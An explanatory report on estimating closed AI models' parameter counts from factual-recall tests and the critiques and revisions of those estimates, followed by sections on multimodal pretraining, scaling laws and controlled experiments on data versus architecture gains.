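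Li measured the error by leaving out one open model at a time, refitting the line to the other 88 and predicting the missing model's size. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.59, and 87.6% were within a factor of 3. Some predictions were much further off, such as a sevenfold overestimate for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and an estimate of 18 billion parameters for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters.

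Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the estimate for GPT-5.5 is six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line. Much of GPT-5.5's lead comes from the sixth tier, where it scored 43.2% with reasoning switched on and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.0%. A model that matched GPT-5.5 on the other tiers but scored zero on this one would be estimated at 3.7 trillion parameters. Open models' scores on the sixth tier barely rose with size, partly because Li filled it with questions that Kimi K2.5, one of the largest open models, had failed. Those scores therefore give little indication of how many parameters a score of 43% requires.

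Li also used the test to look for models that share parameters. Unrelated models almost never invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the questions that both got wrong. Li also estimated both at 4.1 trillion parameters, as expected if they are the same model with different settings. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 shared few wrong answers with their predecessors, which suggests new training runs, although each comparison used only 11 to 48 questions.

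### Why the estimates shrank

The LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC reran Li's code for *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although according to Li's paper, a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on a tier.

They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that at least two well-cited researchers share. One question asks which country contains Cape Simpson, and the answer key lists Greenland as the answer, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too.

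The floor at zero mattered much more than the faulty questions. Small models tend to guess when they don't know an answer, so without a floor they score far below zero on hard tiers. Benjamin and Lawrence found that removing the floor lowered the average score from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion. The line therefore became almost twice as steep, rising by 0.28 instead of 0.147 for each tenfold increase in size.

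On a steeper line, the same lead in score corresponds to a smaller lead in size. Take a closed model that scores 10 points more than the line predicts for a model with one trillion parameters:

- with the floor, its estimated size is 10^(0.10/0.147) = 4.8 trillion
- without the floor, it is 10^(0.10/0.28) = 2.3 trillion

The gap widens as the lead grows, which is how the way tiny models guess changed the estimate for GPT-5.5. Without the floor, the estimate for the version that answers without extra reasoning fell from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion, and removing the flagged questions lowered it to about 1.5 trillion. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.1 trillion, compared with 4.0 trillion in Li's paper. The intervals also widened, to between 0.26 and 8.3 trillion for GPT-5.5.

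The lower figures aren't obviously better. One commenter pointed out that any scoring rule is arbitrary and that the line fits the open models less well without the floor, explaining 81.5% of the variation instead of 91.7%. But the correction seems to improve accuracy for large models, which is what matters here. Benjamin and Lawrence list both estimates for four open models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the corrected one is closer to the truth for three of them. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, fell from 3.1 trillion to 0.68 trillion.

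The corrected estimates may understate the differences among the largest closed models. They make GPT-5.5 only 10% larger than GPT-5, but SemiAnalysis' *The coding assistant breakdown* calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first new scale-up of pretraining since GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.5 was priced at twice as much as GPT-5.4. OpenAI could have increased the training data or active parameters instead of total parameters, but a larger model is at least as likely. Benjamin and Lawrence present the estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the method depends too heavily on small choices, not as a claim about the model's actual size.

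### Li's reply and revision

Li largely agreed in a comment on the critique, where he wrote that he had produced the paper, code, data and website with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He recalculated the estimates under ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. They ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 1.7 to 3.6 trillion for Opus 4.7, and he concluded that "no single point estimate is honest". He had originally chosen the settings for their fit to the open models. But Benjamin and Lawrence found that a milder penalty of −0.25 fitted even better and gave closed models sizes that seemed too low to them, so a good fit to open models isn't enough to show which estimates are right.

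Li's revised paper removes many faulty questions, uses 93 open models and drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can fall below zero and the floor no longer matters. Li now estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and Opus 4.7 has 0.54 trillion.

Dropping the penalty creates a different problem because a refusal then counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude models often refuse when unsure, while GPT-4.1 almost always guesses. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters, four times as large as Opus 4.7. With a penalty of −2, Opus 4.7 comes out slightly larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the revised test and its successor, Sonnet 4, only 51.1%, mostly because Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions and the older model 15%. The revised formula converts these scores to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic is unlikely to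 have made its new model 22 times smaller, and Li says that estimates for models that refuse often should be read as lower bounds.

The table compares the estimates with figures from other sources, all in trillions of parameters. Figures marked "mixed evidence" are Thompson's and are based on prices, benchmark scores, hardware, rumours and private conversations with laboratories.

| Model | April paper | Corrected by the critics | Revised paper | Figure from elsewhere |
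|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | – | – | 1.8 (leak) |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | – | – | 0.2 (price and speed) |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 | – | – | 3 (stated by Musk) |
| Grok 4 | 3.2 | – | – | 3 (stated by Musk) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | – | 3 (mixed evidence) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | – | 5 (mixed evidence) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 3.5 | – |

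The Grok models offer the best check on the method because Musk has stated their size. Li's April estimate for Grok 4 was close, but the one for Grok 3 was about 30% too low, even though both models share a base. These results give the method reasonable support at 3 trillion parameters but don't test it at 10 trillion. The estimates for GPT-4o may disagree partly because the methods measure different things. Price and speed reveal little about inactive experts.

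Reasoning before answering can also change a model's estimated size, although it adds no parameters. Under the April scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 2.4 trillion parameters without reasoning and 5.3 trillion with it, and Li's main table used the higher figure. With the critics' corrections, the two estimates differ by a factor of only 1.2.

### Total parameters and the densing law

Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed the main patterns among open models, but not the size estimates for closed ones. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size in every reasonable subset of models they used. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters. In Li's April paper, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 51%.

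That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. The typical error in predicted size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters. But other comparisons by Benjamin and Lawrence also suggest that recall depends more on total parameters. A mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as a dense model with 600 billion, and much better than a dense model with 37 billion. A model evidently stores facts across all its experts, including the ones it doesn't use for a given token.

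The other finding concerns the densing law, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's own parameter count. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months (Li uses 3.5). If density grew this fast for every capability, a small new model would soon contain as much knowledge as a large old one.

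To test this, Li added release dates to the regression for 96 open-weight models released between September 2023 and April 2026. In this version, a tenfold increase in size goes with a score 0.136 points higher. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained 0.136 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5 = 0.0117 a month, or about 14 percentage points a year. The measured change was −0.0010 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0031 to +0.0008. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis with and without the floor, with adjustments for each developer and model family, and without the landmark models, and the change stayed close to zero every time.

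Li overstated this result by presenting it as a refutation of the densing law. The law describes performance on tasks such as reasoning and coding, where models of a given size have improved quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, open models of a fixed size gained about 2 percentage points a month. Li showed that factual recall did not improve in the same way. Better training can teach a small model to reason well, but among the models tested, knowing more obscure facts still took more parameters.

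This also explains why ordinary benchmarks are poor guides to size. Size explained only 52% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 90% for Li's test on the same models. A newer model may score higher on GPQA because it was trained better, not because it is larger.

### Reports of ten-trillion-parameter models

Press reports have put Claude Mythos and GPT-6 near ten trillion parameters. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a size for these models, so the accuracy of the reports depends on the estimates behind them.

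The best-known estimate of this size is 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, from Li's April regression. Li no longer stands by it, and his revised estimate is half as large. Thompson's estimate of about 5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 matches Li's April figure for that model, and Thompson treats such agreement as a reason for more confidence. But the corrected test gives 1.4 trillion for the same model, so the match may be a coincidence.

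The figure of 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos 5 is a guess based on hardware. Nesov bases his compute estimates on the chips that Anthropic probably had, and he links Mythos to a hypothetical model with 10 trillion total parameters and 1.3 trillion active ones. He calculates that such a model would earn a gross margin of 83% to 89% at Anthropic's prices, which is consistent with outside estimates of the company's margins. That makes the guess plausible, but the prices would fit other sizes too. If the model cost twice as much to serve, the margin would still be 66% to 78%, and if it cost half as much, the margin would be above 90%.

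The revised estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5 is the closest thing to a measurement of the size of Anthropic's largest models. Its 90% interval runs from about 1.1 to 11 trillion, which just includes ten trillion, and refusals could have lowered the estimate.

The case for GPT-6 is even weaker. Li's April estimates don't include any GPT-6 model, and we can't assume the GPT-5.5 figure applies, because OpenAI may have made GPT-6 larger or smaller. Musk has described a closed model with six trillion parameters, and one with ten trillion is technically possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish that either Mythos or GPT-6 is that large.

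## Images, audio and video in training

Developers once trained their largest models mostly on text, but since 2025 many have added images, audio and video. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for doing so: text is only a simplified record of the physical world, and high-quality text is running out. The second reason matters to the dispute about scaling because a shortage of text would slow the growth of training unless other data could take its place.

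### Turning images and sounds into tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. For text, it looks up one vector for each token. For images, software cuts each image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use patches of 32 × 32 pixels and convert them with a single layer, so an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. More often, developers use an encoder, a separate network already trained to recognise what is in an image.

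These vectors are enough for a model that takes in images but writes only text. A model that also creates images needs something to predict. One solution is a tokenizer that replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list, so the model can predict pieces of an image the way it predicts pieces of a word. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses an image tokenizer with about 131,000 entries, as many as its text tokenizer. Another solution is diffusion, in which the model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step.

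A video is a series of images. Tong's team took one frame per second and shrank it to 224 × 224 pixels. In one version, the team split each frame into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 256 tokens per frame and about 920,000 per hour of video. An audio tokenizer cuts a recording into short segments and replaces each with a code. Khandelwal's team used 40 tokens per second of audio, or 144,000 per hour.

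An hour-long lecture at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 text tokens. The same lecture could count as 144,000 tokens if a model learns from the sound, or 920,000 if it learns from the pictures. Under the 6ND rule, every token takes the same amount of compute for a given model, so training on the pictures would take about 77 times as much compute as training on the transcript.

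### Adding vision to a finished model

Developers usually make a model multimodal by connecting an image encoder to an already trained language model and continuing training on images and text together. This approach, called late fusion, reuses a language model that was expensive to train. According to Wu and colleagues, its drawback is that the two parts were first trained separately, on different data and for different purposes. In native multimodal training, the model learns from all types of data from the start.

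A model can learn from text and images together from the start and still use a separate image encoder. Tong's team trained its transformer from scratch on both but used a ready-made image encoder, which stayed unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared designs with and without an encoder in a study of 457 models and found no inherent advantage for the encoder. Models without one did better at small sizes and were more efficient to train, although the designs differed little at larger sizes, according to a summary in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026).

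### ERNIE 5.0

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 2.4 trillion parameters, trained from scratch on text, images, video and audio. The model can understand and produce all four. It turns every input into tokens and joins the tokens into one sequence, which a single transformer processes.

Baidu calls the training method next-group-of-tokens prediction. For text, the model predicts the next token, with some extra training to predict several tokens ahead. For an image, it first predicts a low-resolution version, then uses that to predict progressively finer versions. It predicts all the tokens of one resolution at the same time, which is much faster than predicting them one by one. Baidu treats an image as a video with a single frame. For longer videos, the model also uses the earlier frames.

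Audio has 12.5 steps per second, each with several codes. The first code captures what someone is saying, and the others add details such as the tone of the voice. Baidu's model predicts these codes at successive layers near the top of the network, feeding each one back in before predicting the next, because placing them all one after another would have made the sequence very long.

Despite its "shared token space", ERNIE 5.0 represents images differently for understanding than for generation. Baidu found that the compressed tokens used to generate images lose details that matter for understanding them. For input images, the model therefore uses richer vectors from two encoder networks, one better at capturing local detail and the other at capturing meaning. A small attention module merges these vectors, turning every four neighbouring patches of an image, or 16 patches from four frames of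 a video, into one token. A separately trained diffusion model sharpens the images and videos that ERNIE 5.0 generates.

ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses less than 3% of its parameters, or at most about 72 billion, for any token. In earlier ERNIE models, Baidu used separate experts for different types of data. In ERNIE 5.0, one router chooses from the same pool of experts for all tokens and receives no label indicating whether a token came from text, an image or a sound.

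Baidu then recorded which experts the router used. It used some heavily for every type of data and others mainly for one type, although nobody had assigned them to it. Text shared more of its most-used experts with audio than with images or video, but its overlap with images and video grew in the deeper layers. Baidu interprets this growth as a shift from features specific to one type of data towards shared meanings. The router used largely different experts for understanding images and for generating them.

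Tong's team found the opposite in its own mixture-of-experts model. The experts the model used most for understanding images were also those it used most for generating them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. A likely reason is that Tong's model uses the same image encoder for both tasks, while ERNIE 5.0 uses different inputs for each. The overlap may therefore depend more on how developers encode images than on the tasks themselves.

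The experts' specialisation does not show that shared routing works better than separate experts. Baidu writes in its introduction that ablations (experiments that change one part of a design at a time) support shared routing, but the ablations it reports test elastic training instead. This method runs most training steps on the full model and the rest on a reduced version, with fewer layers, fewer experts or fewer experts per token. Baidu can then extract smaller models from the large one without pretraining them separately.

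Baidu tested this on a model with 3.2 billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens:

| What Baidu varied | Loss after ordinary training | Loss of the full model after elastic training | Loss of a reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1.945 | 1.941 | 2.137 with 12 of 16 layers |
| Total experts | 1.957 | 1.964 | 2.218 with 32 of 64 experts |
| Experts per token | 1.945 | 1.969 | 1.971 with 4 of 8, 2.175 with 1 of 8 |

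Halving the number of experts used per token barely raised the loss, while removing layers or whole experts raised it noticeably. At full scale, Baidu cut an experimental ERNIE 5.0 to 35.8% of its total parameters and trained it further. The smaller model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 75.6 for the full model. This suggests that total parameter count can be a poor guide to how well a model does on these tests.

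Tong's team came closer to running the missing experiment. When it replaced a fixed division between text and image parameters with a mixture of experts, text perplexity fell from 15.06 to 12.49. But mixtures of experts also have many more total parameters, so the improvement can't all be attributed to learned routing. In another test, keeping one expert always active for text and another for images lowered perplexity only from 14.80 to 14.79. Whether experts have fixed roles seems to matter little compared with how many there are.

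Baidu also did not train a text-only version of ERNIE 5.0 for comparison. Before post-training, the model scored 65% on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Kimi K2 scored 52%. But ERNIE 5.0 has more than twice as many parameters, and factual recall rises with total size, so these scores can't be used to tell whether training on images and sound helped.

### Kimi and DeepSeek

The Kimi models take in text, images and video but output only text. Wu and colleagues classify Kimi K2.5 as late fusion, because Moonshot AI attached an image encoder to an existing language model. Moonshot calls the model natively multimodal. Both descriptions have some basis, because Moonshot included images in pretraining but not from the beginning. It started from Kimi K2 and continued pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data, nearly as many as it had used for Kimi K2 itself.

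Moonshot AI also claims a native multimodal architecture for Kimi K3, but doesn't say in its announcement how much data it used. The company reports 81.6% on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, compared with the 68.6% that Baidu reports for ERNIE 5.0. Kimi K3 is a later and larger model, so comparing the scores doesn't show which design is better. But a model can evidently understand images well without being able to generate them.

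DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and works only with text. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the best closed models. A model can therefore reach this size and reason near the frontier without images or sound. But DeepSeek added images to the training data of V4.1-Flash.

### Whether types of data help or compete

When one model learns from several types of data, they can help each other, or they can compete for its parameters and training time. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed a formula for the balance. They trained models on single types of data and on pairs, and wrote the loss on a pair as

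joint loss = average of the two separate losses − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

S is a constant benefit from combining the two. The last two terms are the penalty from competition, which shrinks as the model (N) and the data (D) grow. Two separate models do better than one joint model until the scale is large enough for the benefit to exceed the penalty. The team called this threshold the competition barrier, predicted where it would lie for speech and text, and trained a model that crossed it as predicted.

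If the benefit really is constant, competition is a problem only for small models, but the test covered just one pair. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* also criticises the designs of several studies. Researchers often add plain text to a set of captioned images, which changes both the share of paired examples and the total amount of data, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

Studies from 2026 fitted separate scaling laws for text and other data. The table shows how fast the best model size grows with compute (C). An exponent of 0.5 means parameters and data should grow at the same rate, as in the Chinchilla law, and a lower exponent means extra compute should go mostly to data.

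| Study | Range | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, as cited by Khandelwal and colleagues | 457 models | – | C^0.53 | – |
| Tong and colleagues, dense models | up to 10²¹ FLOP | C^0.47 | C^0.37 | – |
| Tong and colleagues, mixtures of experts | up to 10²¹ FLOP | C^0.41 | C^0.36 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | 71 million to 3 billion active parameters | C^0.65 | C^0.62 to C^0.69 | – |
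| Khandelwal and colleagues | 268 runs, 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | C^0.62 |

The teams measured different things, which helps explain why their results disagree. Wu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the text that accompanies images, Tong and colleagues measured how well it removes noise from images, and Khandelwal and colleagues measured how well it predicts image tokens and their captions. Khandelwal's team also counted total parameters, while the other two teams counted the active parameters in their mixture-of-experts models.

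If Tong's exponents are right, the best ratio of image data to text rises steeply with the size of a dense model. The best amount of image data grows as N^(0.63/0.37), where N is the number of parameters, and the best amount of text grows as N^(0.53/0.47), so the ratio grows as about N^0.57. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as much image data relative to text as one with a billion, and developers would have to give it too few images or too much text. The exponents for mixtures of experts are closer together, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 10. This may be one reason why developers of multimodal models favour mixtures of experts.

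Khandelwal's team estimated the competition directly. In its formula, a given amount of text works like a smaller amount when images share the training run:

effective text = actual text × e^(−0.558 × share of images)

With one trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, images make up 9% of the data, and the text has the effect of about 950 billion tokens. The formula corrects for parameters in a similar way, so the model learns text as if it had about 96% of its parameters. The reduction is much larger for audio. If audio makes up 10% of the training data, the model learns it as if it had only 19% of its parameters. Audio has no clear effect on how the model learns text or images.

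The competition comes partly from generating images. When the team separated image understanding from image generation, text helped understanding but interfered with generation. Tong and colleagues did not find this interference, and their model generated better images when they added text to a fixed amount of visual data. They used diffusion rather than image tokens, so whether text helps may depend on how a model generates images.

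Tong's team also found that image captions can interfere with learning from text, an effect that has little to do with vision. It trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of multimodal data. Adding video without captions slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, while adding images with captions made it slightly worse, probably because captions are written differently from other text. On a second set of texts, less like the training data, all the multimodal models did a little worse than the text-only one.

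These results suggest that developers can add images with little loss of language ability. But the largest of these runs used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Khandelwal's team tested its scaling law on a model with 12.6 billion parameters, about 50% larger than any used to fit the law, and predicted the losses well. Nobody has published such a test at a trillion parameters.

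### Whether images improve reasoning about text

To replace scarce text, images have to improve what a model can do with text, not just leave its language ability intact. Results from Wu and colleagues seem at first to show that they do. They trained models on up to 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens and calculated how much compute each mixture needed to predict text as well as a text-only model. The mixture with the highest share of multimodal data needed 16.9% more compute in total, but about 10% less compute for text. By this measure, each unit of compute used on multimodal data replaced a little over a third of a unit used on text.

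The multimodal data also contained text, in captions and in web pages with pictures, so the benefit might have come from that text. Three months later, the same group tested this in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) by training pairs of models on exactly the same words in the same order. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding of the same length in their place. Their losses on plain text differed by no more than about 0.13% in either direction. The images themselves apparently did not help the models predict ordinary text, and the earlier saving probably came from the words around them.

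The images did help in narrower ways. Models trained with images were better at predicting captions, and this advantage grew with compute, from about 3% to 8%. More surprisingly, they were better at text-only spatial problems, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. The largest model scored 44.3% on these problems with images and 39.9% without. But this advantage did not grow steadily with model size. It was 3.6 points for the second-smallest model, about 1.2 points for two larger ones, and absent at one of the six sizes. Each comparison also used only a single pair of runs. On 15 general language tests, average scores were nearly the same with and without images.

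The best evidence that images can add to language ability comes from training on pictures of document pages. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on text extracted from the same documents. The models trained on pictures did better across several starting models and benchmarks. A page image preserves figures, equations and layout, which extraction often damages or drops. This approach gets more out of documents that developers already have, rather than bringing in new material as photographs and films would.

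### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of the stock of public text written by people: about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully be trained on the same text. It projects that, if trends continue, developers will train on datasets as large as the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

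DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. How soon developers run out depends on how they use additional compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the Chinchilla rule calls for about 2.2 times as much data each year (the square root of 5), and datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in less than three years. The largest disclosed datasets have grown more slowly. Llama 3.1 405B used 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, so the amount roughly doubled in two years. At that rate, reaching 300 trillion would take about six more years. Closed laboratories may already use more data than DeepSeek, but they don't publish their totals.

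Measured only in tokens, images, audio and video could add a great deal of training data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they might triple the amount available. With the settings Tong and colleagues used, a million hours of video would produce about 0.9 trillion tokens, and matching the whole stock of text would take about 330 million hours. Tong and colleagues write that vast quantities of unlabelled video remain largely unused.

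In the controlled experiments, training on visual data left general language ability roughly unchanged, so more video would not make up for a shortage of text in law, mathematics or programming. Visual data might help with spatial and physical problems, and it is essential for a model that has to work with images. The argument that video will allow scaling to continue is therefore stronger for models of the physical world than for language models.

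Repeating visual data doesn't help much either. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over the same images is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, a third pass 23% and a fifth only 3%. However many times the images are repeated, a model learns no more than it would from one pass over about twice as many different images. For audio, the limit is about 2.8 times as much data. Earlier research on text found that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as training on new data. The difference may be partly due to model design, since mixture-of-experts models also overfit more quickly on repeated text.

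### What developers disclose about multimodal data

Baidu describes the training data of ERNIE 5.0 as "trillions of text tokens and multimodal instances". It doesn't separate images from video or audio, or say how much data an "instance" contains. It reports batch sizes of up to 56 million tokens but not the number of batches, so outsiders can't calculate the total. Moonshot gives a more specific figure for Kimi K2.5, 15 trillion tokens, but that figure combines text with visual data. Khandelwal and colleagues say that developers treat such details as trade secrets.

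Public datasets are a poor guide to what AI companies train on, because the companies can also use data from their own services and licensed material. MINT-1T, a large open collection of images and text, has about one trillion tokens. An open speech collection with a million hours of audio would have about 0.14 trillion tokens, at 40 tokens per second of audio.

Multimodal training has spread, but the amount of data it uses is harder to document. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on text alone, then added images and video in K2.5 and K3, and DeepSeek added images between V4 and V4.1-Flash. No developer has published comparable totals of multimodal data for successive models, so there is no growth rate like the one for training compute. Even with such totals, a rise could be misleading, because sampling two frames per second instead of one would double the number of video tokens without adding any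 new video.

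## Controlled experiments on compute, data and model design

When a new model beats an old one, its developer has usually changed the compute, the data and the design together, so researchers can't tell from the release history which change mattered most. They can separate the effects by training many models and changing one thing at a time. They express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, so a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the training compute has a gain of 3×. These experiments are small, because few people outside the AI laboratories can pay for even one frontier training run.

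### The Patel and Han experiment

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han ran the most direct comparison of data with model design, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They picked one openly published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and each includes the architecture, the method for adjusting the parameters, their starting values and the learning rate schedule. The data sets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had voted for, to Ultra-FineWeb. The later data sets draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use classifiers that predict which pages will improve a model.

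Patel and Han trained models using combinations of these recipes and data sets, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The combinations form a grid with recipes along one side and data sets along the other, so either can be changed while the other stays fixed. One corner of the grid has the 2019 version of both.

Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss, because a model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on. Benchmark scores vary more than loss from one run to the next, so they trained models several times with different random starting points. Some noise remains, and because scores rise slowly with compute, a small error in a score can become a large error in the compute-equivalent gain.

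At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data yielded a 12.0× gain and better model recipes a 3.7× gain. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year, with data accounting for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The gains seemed mostly independent. An additive model with a fixed effect for each recipe and each data set explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe helped about as much on old data as on new.

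The 12.0× figure depends on what the tests measure. Beren Millidge had argued a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that better data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. Millidge remarks that Llama 2 probably contains more information than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the spam of various periods, but that nobody considers this knowledge worth measuring. Developers choose data that helps with the tasks they care about. That choice raises scores on the ten question-answering benchmarks, but might not on a test of random web text.

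### Whether the result holds for large models

The largest runs in the grid use 10¹⁹ FLOP. Frontier runs use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least ten million times as much, and GPT-3 used about 31,000 times as much as the grid's largest runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText contains more tokens than that, so at this scale the experiment would mostly measure the quality of the data and hardly test the benefit of more data.

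Patel and Han themselves doubt that the split applies to large models. They think model research contributed mainly by making it possible to use large amounts of compute. As models grow, training can become unstable and memory can run out. Many important inventions, such as mixtures of experts and more efficient forms of attention, removed these obstacles, but they do little for a model that fits easily on a few chips.

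Data quality may also matter less to a large model, because it has enough capacity to learn from poor text without learning less from the rest. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, using a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models on the full sample and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it, and measured loss on three cleaner collections of text. With 15 million parameters, models trained on most of the filtered versions had lower loss than those trained on the full sample. From 330 million parameters upwards, the full sample gave lower loss than all five filtered versions once training had gone on for long enough.

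The large models even learned from damaged text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order to the training data, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together.

This doesn't mean that frontier developers should stop filtering, because the models in the experiment went over a tiny data set many times, so compute was plentiful and data scarce. The team also estimated that all 240 trillion tokens of its Common Crawl collection would beat a version with standard filtering only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Below that level, filtering should still help, but very strict filtering may not. One well-known data set keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens, and a developer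 would have to go over it almost nine times to train on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 12.0× gain from data is therefore probably too high for frontier models, but nobody has measured by how much.

Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which laboratories use widely. If synthetic data can't add much to human-written text, the largest source of gains in their experiment will eventually run out.

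### Where gains from model design come from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when researchers at MIT retrained small models with and without the best-known inventions of that period, they found only a small part of this gain.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the activation function, the encoding of word positions, or the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2×. The separate gains multiply to 21.7× over the older design, but a model with all the improvements achieved only 7.9×. Some improvements evidently fix the same problem, so multiplying their separate gains overstates their combined effect. Including other researchers'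 estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76×, roughly 1/290 of 22,000×.

The older design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they found that the remaining loss fell with compute (C) as

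LSTM: C^−0.067  transformer: C^−0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's efficiency gain therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The team measured a gain of 7.9× at a high loss and 29× at a lower one, and estimated about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

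An improvement like this is scale-dependent, whereas a scale-independent one gives the same gain at any amount of compute. The smaller changes to the transformer since 2017 were close to scale-independent. Removing all of them left the exponent nearly unchanged, at 0.089.

The gain from replacing Kaplan's scaling law with Chinchilla's also depends on scale, because following Kaplan's rule wastes a larger share of compute as budgets grow. Gundlach's team extrapolated all these effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimated gains of 352× from the transformer, 3.7× from Chinchilla's balance and 2.6× from everything else, for a total of about 3,360×. The transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times larger, and better data could explain some of the difference.

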